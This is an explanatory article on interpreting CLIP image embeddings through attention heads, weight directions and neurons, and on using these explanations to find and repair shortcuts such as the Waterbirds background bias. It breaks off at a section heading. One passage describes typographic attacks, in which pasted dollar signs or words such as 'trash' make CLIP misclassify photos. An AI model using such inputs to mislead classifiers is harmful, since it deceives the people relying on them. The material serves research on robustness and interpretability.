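# Explaining CLIP image embeddings by their features, and using the explanations to find failures

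## CLIP embeddings and what it means to explain them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings share one vector space, in which a photograph of a dog should lie closer to the sentence "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a sheep". Developers use the image embedding as a ready-made description of a picture when they build classifiers, search engines and detectors.

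The numbers in a CLIP embedding have no stated meaning. A classifier built on CLIP may rely on the animal in a photo or on the grass behind it, and nobody can tell which from the vector alone. Explanation methods try to split the embedding into parts that a person can name, and to measure how much each part changes a prediction. If a prediction depends on the grass, the developer has found a likely failure before a user does.

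### Training on captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images, each with text that accompanied it on the internet. They had first tried training a network to predict the caption word for word, but it learned slowly because many different captions suit the same image. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its text.

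A batch holds N pairs, and N was 32,768. The image encoder produces N vectors, the text encoder produces another N, and the program scales every vector to length 1. The dot product of image i with text j is then their cosine similarity, s_ij, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of all the mismatched ones. For image i the quantity to minimise is

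$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

This loss is small when the image's own caption scores far above the other 32,767. The full objective averages this loss with the one obtained by swapping image and text in the formula. The learned temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

CLIP's training objective rewards the encoder for representing whatever helps distinguish one caption from another. It doesn't directly reward keeping properties that captions rarely mention, such as how heavily the image file was compressed, but it puts only weak pressure on the encoder to discard them. The embedding can therefore contain a good deal of information that is rarely found in captions.

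### From pixels to the embedding

Most work on explaining CLIP is about the versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which applies the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, to a sequence of image patches.

ViT-L/14, the largest vision transformer in the original CLIP release, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds to it a second vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also includes a 257th vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. It starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patch vectors.

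These 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers. Each layer adds something to the vectors and overwrites nothing, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write layer l as two additions:

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

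In multi-head self-attention (MSA), each of the layer's 16 attention heads computes, for every vector, weights over all 257 vectors, takes the weighted sum of the linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the stream. This is the only step that moves information between patches or from the patches to the class token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of neurons that works on each vector separately.

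After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token. A final LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the token's 1,024 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A learned matrix then projects the result down to 768 numbers, which are the image embedding.

The final class token is the sum of its starting value and everything the attention heads and MLPs added to it. Because the projection is linear, the embedding is a sum of the same pieces, although LayerNorm complicates this by dividing by a number that depends on the whole vector. Researchers can therefore examine what a single piece added. From here on, a *feature* is any part of the representation that a method treats as one unit, such as the output of an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in the vector space.

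### Two ways to classify with an embedding

A zero-shot classifier needs no further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds the sentences. The prediction is the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" on its own could mean a dog or an athlete, and adding "a type of pet" to the prompt helped on a pet dataset. When they averaged the text embeddings of several prompts for each class, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled images.

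Unlike the zero-shot classifier, a linear probe needs labels. The developer freezes the image encoder, runs a labelled dataset through it, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting vectors. Both classifiers compute a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each class. The zero-shot classifier uses text embeddings as weights, which reflect the 400 million captions CLIP was trained on, while the probe's weights reflect whatever separates the classes in one dataset.

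On that dataset the probe usually wins. Across the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot accuracy was mostly 10 to 25 points lower, and on ImageNet the probe scored 85.4%. The zero-shot classifier did better on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, scoring 88.9% to the probe's 84.2%. It also did better on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, scoring 72.3% to the probe's 66.2%. But the probe still did better on ImageNet-V2, a new test set built to resemble the original. We would expect this pattern if part of the probe's gain came from regularities peculiar to ImageNet-style photos, although we can't tell from accuracy alone which regularities those were.

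Both kinds of classifier are still in use, and the encoder is also still used as a component of larger systems. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) fits linear probes to frozen encoders, including CLIP, to detect people trying to fool a face-recognition camera, for instance with a printed photo. The benchmark also includes SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP trained by scoring each image-text pair on its own instead of against the whole batch.

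Chatbots that accept images use such encoders too. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined 70 vision encoders to three small language models and tested all 210 combinations on 11 benchmarks. Encoders trained on image-text pairs ranked highest, especially the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 2021 still came 25th, about five points behind the leader with the same language model. But these chatbots usually give the language model the vectors of individual patches, so an explanation of the single final embedding applies most directly to zero-shot classifiers and linear probes.

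### Present, contributing, decisive

The claim that a classifier "uses the grass" could mean three things. Grass may be *present* in the embedding, so that a linear probe could detect whether the photo shows any. It may *contribute* to this prediction by raising or lowering the score of a class. Or it may be *decisive*, so that changing the grass would make the classifier pick a different class. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

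A toy example with invented numbers shows how they differ. The embedding of a heavily compressed photo of a dog on a lawn has only three features, at right angles to one another: a dog's muzzle with strength 6, grass with strength 3, and file compression with strength 2. The vector (6, 3, 2) has length 7. The text embedding for "dog" has weights 0.96, 0.28 and 0 on these features. The one for "sheep" has weights 0.3, 0.8 and 0, and the rest of its vector lies in directions that the image embedding lacks. Real CLIP similarities are much lower than the ones these numbers give.

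| Feature removed | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "sheep" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.60 | dog |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.63 | dog |
| Grass | 0.91 | 0.28 | dog |
| Muzzle | 0.23 | 0.67 | sheep |

Compression is present, and a probe could recover it perfectly, but it has no weight in either class. Removing it shortens the image vector, which raises both similarities by the same factor of about 1.04 and doesn't change their order, so compression played no part in the choice of "dog". Grass raised the "dog" score but raised the "sheep" score more, so whether it counts for or against "dog" depends on whether one looks at the score or the lead. The photo would still be classified as a dog without the grass, but not without the muzzle.

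Real embeddings behave like this too. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) compressed each ImageNet photo at one of six settings and trained linear classifiers to recover the setting from the embedding. For some CLIP-type encoders, the classifiers were over 80% accurate, compared with about 17% for guessing.

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and trained probes to name the colour of a given object from CLIP's image embedding. The probes were right 96% of the time on combinations absent from their training data, compared with 12% for guessing. The researchers then used cosine similarity to choose between the true caption and one with the colours swapped. This was right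 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The embedding held the information about which colour went with which object, but the zero-shot comparison made almost no use of it.

They also trained a control encoder to recognise colours without tying them to objects, and a probe on its image embeddings still reached 66%. A probe can therefore do much better than chance on an encoder that never learned which colour belongs to which object, so the evidence that CLIP did learn this is the gap between 66% and 96%.

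*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for language models, using Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. If a probe can predict from a layer's activity whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes the refusal. An experiment that alters the layer supports a stronger claim, but usually only about the average effect over the prompts tested. Saying that the model would have responded differently to a particular prompt is a counterfactual claim about a single case.

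CLIP's last step is easier to analyze than most of a language model, because a short formula computes the score from the embedding. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature's contribution as the change in similarity when that feature is set to zero, which can be computed exactly for one image and one class. Naming the feature correctly is harder. Deleting a direction labelled "grass" from the embedding of a dog photo may change the score differently than replacing the grass with carpet would, because the encoder may have spread grass over several directions or the label may be wrong. A claim about the effect of real grass therefore also needs a test with changed photos.

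### What a heatmap leaves out

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the picture that mattered most to the output. Highlighting the lawn in a photo that the classifier labels "sheep" is useful, but it doesn't show which property of the lawn mattered. The lawn is green, has a fine texture and suggests the countryside, and a heatmap can't separate these properties because they share the same pixels. They also need different fixes, since varying the colours in the training photos might help if the classifier relies on the green, but would do little if it links sheep with the countryside. Gandelsman and colleagues add that heatmaps cannot show the effect of attributes that have no location of their own, such as an object's size or shape. Compression would be another, since it affects the whole image.

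A feature explanation names the property, but it relies on the feature's label and does not by itself show where in the image the property was. Breaking down a single attention head's contribution by patch can add the location, since the head's output is a weighted sum over positions. The location is still approximate, because by the later layers every patch vector also contains information from other patches.

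### When a good average hides a bad group

Whether a contributing feature is a problem depends on the data. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and a class that holds in the training data but not in general, and a classifier that relies on one has learned a *shortcut*. Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on photos in which most sheep stand on grass and most dogs are indoors. Grass then separates the classes nearly as well as the animals do, so the probe will probably give it weight. The probe could also give weight to compression if the sheep photos came from a website that compresses its files heavily. Ramos and colleagues found that traces of processing helped or harmed object recognition depending on how they correlated with the object classes.

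Average accuracy can conceal the damage. Here are invented results on 1,000 test photos with the same imbalance as the training data:

| Group | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep on grass | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Sheep indoors | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Dog indoors | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Dog on grass | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All photos | 1,000 | 917 | 91.7% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 30%. A classifier that used only the background would get 90% of these photos right, so an average of 91.7% is weak evidence that this classifier recognises animals.

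Dreyer and colleagues found that linear probes are more exposed to the problem than zero-shot classifiers. This makes sense because the text embedding for "sheep" was fixed before the developer collected any photos. Zero-shot classifiers can still have the problem, because captions on the internet have their own regularities. Gandelsman and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 48% for CLIP, before any repair, on Waterbirds, a benchmark that shows land birds and water birds on matching and mismatching backgrounds.

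Computing worst-group accuracy requires labeling every test photo by background as well as by animal, which developers have little reason to do unless they already suspect that the background affects predictions. A feature explanation can give them a reason to suspect it. If "grass" is among the largest contributions to the "sheep" score, they know to measure accuracy separately for each animal with and without grass.

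## Attention heads and the background shortcut in bird classification

Attention heads are among CLIP's easier features to isolate, because the encoder computes each head's output separately and then adds the outputs together. Gandelsman and colleagues (ICLR 2024) calculated what each head contributes to the embedding, described the heads in words, and removed the ones that seemed to represent places. CLIP then made far fewer mistakes on birds against unusual backgrounds.

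They used OpenCLIP models, which are openly released versions of CLIP. These models were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs.

### The embedding as a sum

Leaving the final LayerNorm aside for now, the embedding of an image I is the projection matrix P applied to everything that has been added up in the class token:

$$M(I) = P\,[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{\text{cls}}$$

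The term before the two sums comes from the class token's starting value. An attention layer's share splits further, into one piece for each head h and each position i:

$$P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Here z is the vector at position i, α is the weight the head gives that position, and the learned value-output matrix W_VO determines what the head takes from the vector and adds to the class token. Each piece c is a vector of 768 numbers in the space that images and texts share. With 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions, ViT-L/14 has 98,688 such pieces per image. Summing them over positions gives one head's contribution, and summing them over layers and heads gives one patch's contribution. The dot product of either sum with a text embedding is how much it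 raises or lowers the match with that text, before dividing by the image embedding's length.

To account for the LayerNorm, Gandelsman and colleagues record the token's mean and standard deviation while the encoder processes the image, then treat them as constants. They fold the scaling into P and spread the remaining constant evenly over the attention pieces. The sum is exact for that image when every piece is included, but removing a piece makes it an approximation, because the token would have had a different standard deviation without that piece.

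### Most of the direct effect comes from 64 heads

The *direct effect* of a component is the effect of its own term in this sum. A head in an early layer also has indirect effects, because later layers take its output as part of their input. These indirect effects appear in the later layers' terms.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects with mean-ablation. They replaced a term with its average over the ImageNet validation images, left the other terms as the encoder had computed them, and remeasured zero-shot accuracy. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered ViT-L's accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. The smaller ViT-B/16 lost about three points, and the larger ViT-H/14 lost less than two. Replacing the terms of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy dropped drastically when they replaced the last four as well.

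This doesn't show that the MLPs are unnecessary, because they still run during the experiment and the late attention layers still receive everything they compute. A single neuron may therefore have a large indirect effect. But the result does narrow the search, since the 64 heads in the last four attention layers of ViT-L produce most of the direct effect on the embedding.

### Describing a head in words

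A head's contribution is a vector in the same space as the text embeddings, so it can be compared with sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general image descriptions, and then for more examples of patterns they had noticed in the answers, such as colours and letters. This gave them 3,498 candidate sentences. Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, picks the sentences that best account for how one head's output varies from image to image:

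1. Run many images through the encoder and collect the head's contribution to each one.
2. Embed the candidate sentences and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's outputs occupy.
3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every output. For each sentence, compute the variance of these numbers across the images.
4. Choose the sentence with the highest variance.
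5. Subtract the chosen direction from all the head's outputs and from all the remaining sentences, and return to step 3 until there are m sentences.

The aim is a set of sentences T that explains as much variance as possible,

$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{T}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\right\rVert^2$$

where K is the number of images and Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that the chosen sentences span. No formula gives the best set directly, so the algorithm chooses greedily. The subtraction in step 5 prevents it from picking near-duplicates. If "Image with a red color" comes first, a sentence about crimson has little variance left to explain, and a sentence about something else will probably come next.

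The results for ViT-L look orderly for some heads and much less so for others. Layers are counted from 0, so the last four are layers 20 to 23.

| Head | Some of its top descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | a semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval | shapes |
| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | counting |
| Layer 22, head 8 | the letters V, F and D | letters |
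| Layer 21, head 11 | the Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | geographic location |
| Layer 22, head 2 | urban park greenery; a cozy home interior; a subway station | type of place |
| Layer 21, head 7 | a pin; a thimble; a picture taken in Rwanda | unclear |

As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto 60 descriptions and mean-ablated everything else. ViT-L kept 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because a ViT-L head passes its information through only 64 numbers (1,024 divided among 16 heads), so its output varies in about 64 directions rather than 768. Sixty directions inside that space should recover most of the output whatever the sentences mean. The comparison with other candidate pools is better evidence. ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than the 3,498 most common English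 words or 3,498 random vectors at every size tested, from 10 to 60 descriptions per head.

The pool of sentences also limits which roles heads can be assigned. A head that responds to file compression can't receive that label if no sentence mentions compression, and the extra sentences about colours and letters made it easier to find heads with those roles.

Breaking the sum down by patch gives a separate check on the labels. For a photo of the Eiffel Tower, the description "Photo taken in Paris, France" had the largest coefficient in one of the geographic heads, and the contributing patches were those showing the tower. Gandelsman and colleagues also added up each patch's contribution over all heads to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet photos. They classified 75.2% of the pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of the older heatmap methods they tested.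 So the patch contributions seem to follow the content of the picture, even though the late patch vectors already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

### The Waterbirds dataset

If some heads represent places, removing them should make a classifier depend less on the background. Waterbirds is a good dataset for testing this because its makers controlled the backgrounds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, which show either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds (all other species).

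In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a difference in accuracy between backgrounds is good evidence that the background affects the prediction. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network on this data, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group.

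*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports, following earlier work, that three landbird species are mislabeled as waterbirds. These errors particularly affect worst-group figures, so differences of a point or two between methods don't mean much.

Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on Waterbirds, so any association it has between water and waterbirds must come from its training on images and captions.

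### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions of the heads and manually selected the heads whose descriptions concerned geography or the type of place. They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of all these heads together and classified the birds zero-shot.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a prediction. Each head's score is the dot product of its contribution with the difference between two text embeddings, "waterbird" minus "landbird". If the scores sum to a positive number, the prediction is "waterbird". The example has only three heads, and the location head's average contribution over the dataset is 0.

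| Photo | Shape | Colour | Location | Sum | Sum after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull in a forest | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 (landbird) | +0.04 (waterbird) |
| Gull at sea | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.10 (waterbird) | +0.04 (waterbird) |
| Indistinct duck on a lake | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.05 (waterbird) | −0.01 (landbird) |

The ablation corrects the classification of the gull in the forest and narrows the margin for the gull at sea. The duck was classified correctly only because of the lake, so the model misclassifies it after the ablation.

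The results for the real ViT-L follow this pattern. The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), which also uses the dataset.

| Group | Share of training set | Test photos | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 2,255 | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 2,255 | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 642 | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 642 | 93.1% | 92.1% |
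| All test photos | | 5,794 | 73.1% | 84.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by about 25 points, while accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by only one. Average accuracy would have risen only from 92.3% to 93.2%, weighting each group by its share of the training set as Sagawa and colleagues do. Someone looking only at the average could easily have missed the improvement.

The background still affects accuracy after the repair. The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds fell from 47 to 22 points for landbirds and from 27 to 14 for waterbirds. Other heads, including some whose descriptions suggest no clear role, probably also add information about the background to the embedding.

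As a baseline, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten heads at random, repeated this five times, and kept the best result:

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 47.7% | 45.6% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random ablations | 57.7% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Location heads ablated | 72.9% | 57.5% | 43.3% |

For ViT-L, a lucky random choice of heads to remove gains ten points, and using the descriptions to choose them adds roughly fifteen more. Removing a head can also help for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads of a ViT-B version of CLIP one at a time, and found that removing a single head could improve mean recall in image-text retrieval by up to 1.2%. An improvement after ablation is therefore weak evidence about what the head represented unless it is compared with a baseline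 such as removing random heads.

The ViT-H result is the least convincing. Accuracy on the model's worst group, waterbirds on land, rose by six points, but accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Accuracy on landbirds rose on both backgrounds. Part of the change may come from the model answering "landbird" more often. Mean-ablation can cause this because, if the average output of the removed heads favours one class, the ablation shifts every photo towards that class by the same amount.

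### The shortcut was known in advance

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study reliance on backgrounds, so Gandelsman and colleagues knew what to look for and picked the heads to match. The experiment is good evidence that head descriptions can guide a repair, because they chose the heads by reading text rather than by testing which removals raised the score, and the repair needed no training or labelled birds. It isn't evidence that the method would have revealed the shortcut to someone who didn't suspect the background. For that, the researchers would have had to start from CLIP's mistakes, or from the largest contributions to them, and find the location heads without knowing about the shortcut.

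Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, came closer to this by starting from the mistakes. They took photos in which the bird and the background don't match, and calculated how much each head contributed to the choice between the two classes. They then compared the heads that dominated in misclassified photos with those that dominated in correctly classified ones. They treated the heads more prominent in the errors as spurious and mean-ablated them. They also strengthened the heads more prominent in the correct predictions, using class differences listed by GPT-4o. On ViT-L, this raised worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 74.6%. The user doesn't have to read head descriptions but still has to suspect the background first, because someone must either label the background of each validation photo or name the possible backgrounds so that CLIP can label them.

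When Yeo and colleagues repeated the ablation of hand-picked location heads on ViT-L, worst-group accuracy reached only 61.8%, compared with the 72.9% originally reported. Their starting accuracy was also lower, so the prompts or the choice of heads may have differed. They also tried the ablation on CounterAnimal, a test with 45 ImageNet classes in easier and harder surroundings, such as snow and grass. It lowered ViT-L's accuracy on the harder photos from 66.1% to 62.5% and hurt the other two model sizes as well. Removing a head removes all the information it carries, some of which may help distinguish 45 classes even if it misleads a classifier with two.

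Yeo and colleagues suggest that this may be because some heads seem to represent the background itself, and others the association between a background and a type of bird. When they asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, ablating the background heads reduced accuracy much more than ablating the association heads did. If they are right, a head described as "location" may carry information that other tasks need, and the association heads are a better target for repair. They did not find the same separation for gender bias, so it may not be a general feature of CLIP.

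Ablation can also fail to show that a head matters. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in a vision transformer, not CLIP, that gave about a third of its attention to annotations in most of the chest X-rays examined. Ablating this head alone had no measurable effect on the output of a classifier fine-tuned for diagnosis, and the result was the same in a second classifier. The paper's explanation is that transformers spread information over several heads, so the others can compensate. But the result would look the same if the diagnosis didn't depend on the annotations at all. Attention weights show where a head takes its input from, which is closer to showing that information is present than that it determines the output. Gandelsman and colleagues reduced the redundancy problem by ablating all the heads they had labeled as location heads at once, but any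 location heads they missed could still have compensated.

The paper lists two limitations. It studies only direct effects, so it does not trace how earlier layers supply the late heads with information about the scene. Many heads also have no clear role, possibly because they represent nothing coherent, because the pool of sentences lacks the right one, or because some heads have a role only in combination.

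### Directions inside a head

A head that mixes several properties may still contain directions that each correspond to one. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look for these directions in the weights themselves. Their method is called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). TEXTSPAN needs a large set of images to see how a head's output varies, and if the set contains no photos of snow, it can't find a direction for snow. SITH avoids this by analysing the value-output matrix with a singular value decomposition:

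$$W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

In this paper's notation, vectors are rows that multiply the matrix from the left. The head multiplies a patch vector's component along the input direction u_j by σ_j and adds that much of the output direction v_j. The last four layers of ViT-L have 64 heads with 64 such pairs each, or 4,096 pairs in total.

To label an output direction, Gentile and colleagues project it into the space of the text embeddings and approximate it by a sum of a few concepts with nonnegative weights, much as other methods do with a whole image embedding. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million entries. A standard greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the concept that best matches the unexplained part of the vector, which often produces an accurate but incoherent list. Their variant, COMP, gives a bonus to concepts that resemble the ones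 already chosen.

The strongest output direction of head 8 in layer 23 was labeled "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and the next ones were labeled as purple and blue. The strongest direction of head 7 in layer 22 was about winter, which fits the seasonal descriptions TEXTSPAN had found for that head. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a head can subtract the "red" direction as well as add it. But the labels use only positive weights, so they describe only one end of each direction.

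The method, which Gentile and colleagues call data-free, finds the directions without images but needs image data to label them, because image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space. The researchers correct for this by subtracting an average image embedding, which they compute from a dataset of 12 million captioned images.

For Waterbirds, they gave the concept lists to a language model, GPT-5-mini, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each was related to backgrounds or locations. They set σ to zero for every direction rated 3 or higher:

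| Edit to ViT-L | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TEXTSPAN's location heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH's background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing directions did slightly better than removing whole heads in this comparison, but worse than the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues had reported with mean-ablation, so the finer edit is not clearly better on Waterbirds. Its advantage would be that it leaves the rest of each head intact, which should matter more on a test like CounterAnimal. Unlike the earlier ablation, it changes the weights, which alters what a head adds to every patch vector and so indirectly affects later layers too. The language model's instructions named backgrounds and locations, so the edit again repaired a known shortcut.

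Other edits had small effects. Gentile and colleagues removed directions related to violence, nudity and other unsafe content, then measured how often CLIP retrieved the safe match among its top ten results. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task and weakening the others improved zero-shot accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft.

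They also used SITH to examine what fine-tuning changes. They fine-tuned the value and output matrices of the last four layers on datasets of flowers, pets or birds, and compared the heads before and after. The output directions stayed nearly the same, which suggests that the labels of a head's main directions mostly remain valid after this kind of training. They then decomposed the difference between the new and old weights. GPT-5-mini judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new task, with concepts such as "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset and "black catbird" for the bird dataset.

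A developer who fine-tunes CLIP on their own photos could inspect the weight difference in the same way. If directions about forests or lakes appeared after training on birds, the developer would have reason to test the classifier on other backgrounds, even if nobody had suspected a background shortcut. Gentile and colleagues did not try this on a dataset with a known shortcut, so it is unclear whether the shortcut would stand out among the thousands of other directions.

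## Neurons with several meanings and images that exploit them

A CLIP attention head outputs dozens of numbers, so ablating it can remove useful information along with the misleading part. A neuron outputs a single number for each position in the image, which makes it a more natural candidate for a feature with a single meaning. Some CLIP neurons respond to one recognisable subject, but others respond to several. Researchers have used neurons with several meanings to predict which objects in a scene would push CLIP towards a wrong class.

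### Neurons that respond to a subject and its written name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older design than the vision transformer. For each neuron they examined in the last convolutional layer, they gathered the photos that activated it most, generated images to activate it strongly, and tested its response to pictures of English words. One neuron responded to photos of Spider-Man and of spiders, comic-book drawings of him, and the printed word "spider". They called such neurons multimodal. Neuroscientists had earlier found human brain cells that behave the same way, such as one that responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

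In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable and 6% not. The other 18% were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several things with no obvious connection. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%. Some polysemantic neurons responded to things with similarly spelled names, such as one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

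A label based on the strongest responses can also be too narrow. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand for a Donald Trump neuron, and more than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to him. But the neuron also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence.

Because these neurons respond to written words, text in a picture can mislead the classifier. One neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to dollar signs. Goh and colleagues pasted a short row of dollar signs in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, and a linear probe on CLIP classified 36.4% of the photos as piggy banks. Adding the word "trash" caused 95.4% of photos to be classified as waste containers, and adding "meow" caused 46.5% to be classified as Siamese cats. The researchers found all three attacks by looking through the neurons. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses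 Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP models remain vulnerable to inserted text.

### What a neuron contributes through later heads

The neurons in a vision transformer are in its MLPs. For each patch vector and for the class token, a neuron computes an activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The neuron's direct effect includes only what it adds to the class token, and that contribution is nearly the same for every image. What it adds to a patch vector can reach the embedding only through a later attention head, so the direct effect excludes it.

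The indirect effect includes these routes through later layers. Researchers can measure it by mean-ablating the neuron and rerunning the rest of the network, but other neurons may compensate for the loss, as other attention heads can.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measure what a neuron contributes through the later attention heads. For a neuron in layer l and an image I, with m running over the later layers, this *second-order effect* is

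$$\phi(I) = \sum_{m>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i} \big(\alpha_i^{m,h}\, p_i\big)\,\big(P\, W_{VO}^{m,h}\, w\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image and multiplies the neuron's activation p at position i by the attention weight α that a later head gives to that position. The second bracket is the neuron's output vector w after that head and the final projection have been applied, so it depends only on the network's weights. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on a patch and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the contribution is 0.6 times the vector in the second bracket. Summing over positions, heads and layers gives one vector in the space that images and texts share.

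The formula for the second-order effect leaves out a neuron's influence on later MLPs and on where later heads attend.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. The neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the second-order effects of layer 9, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. Mean-ablating its indirect effects instead left accuracy at 52.3%, and they attribute the difference to the network compensating. The indirect figure is closer to what would happen if the neurons were missing. The second-order figure measures what the neurons contribute while the network runs normally, so it doesn't show that any one neuron is decisive.

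The researchers conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. They ranked images by the size of a neuron's effect, then replaced that effect with its average. Doing this on all but the top-ranked images changed accuracy little, but doing it on the 100 top-ranked images lowered accuracy significantly. Different neurons matter for different images, so a layer can be important even though each of its neurons matters for few images.

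### From a direction to words

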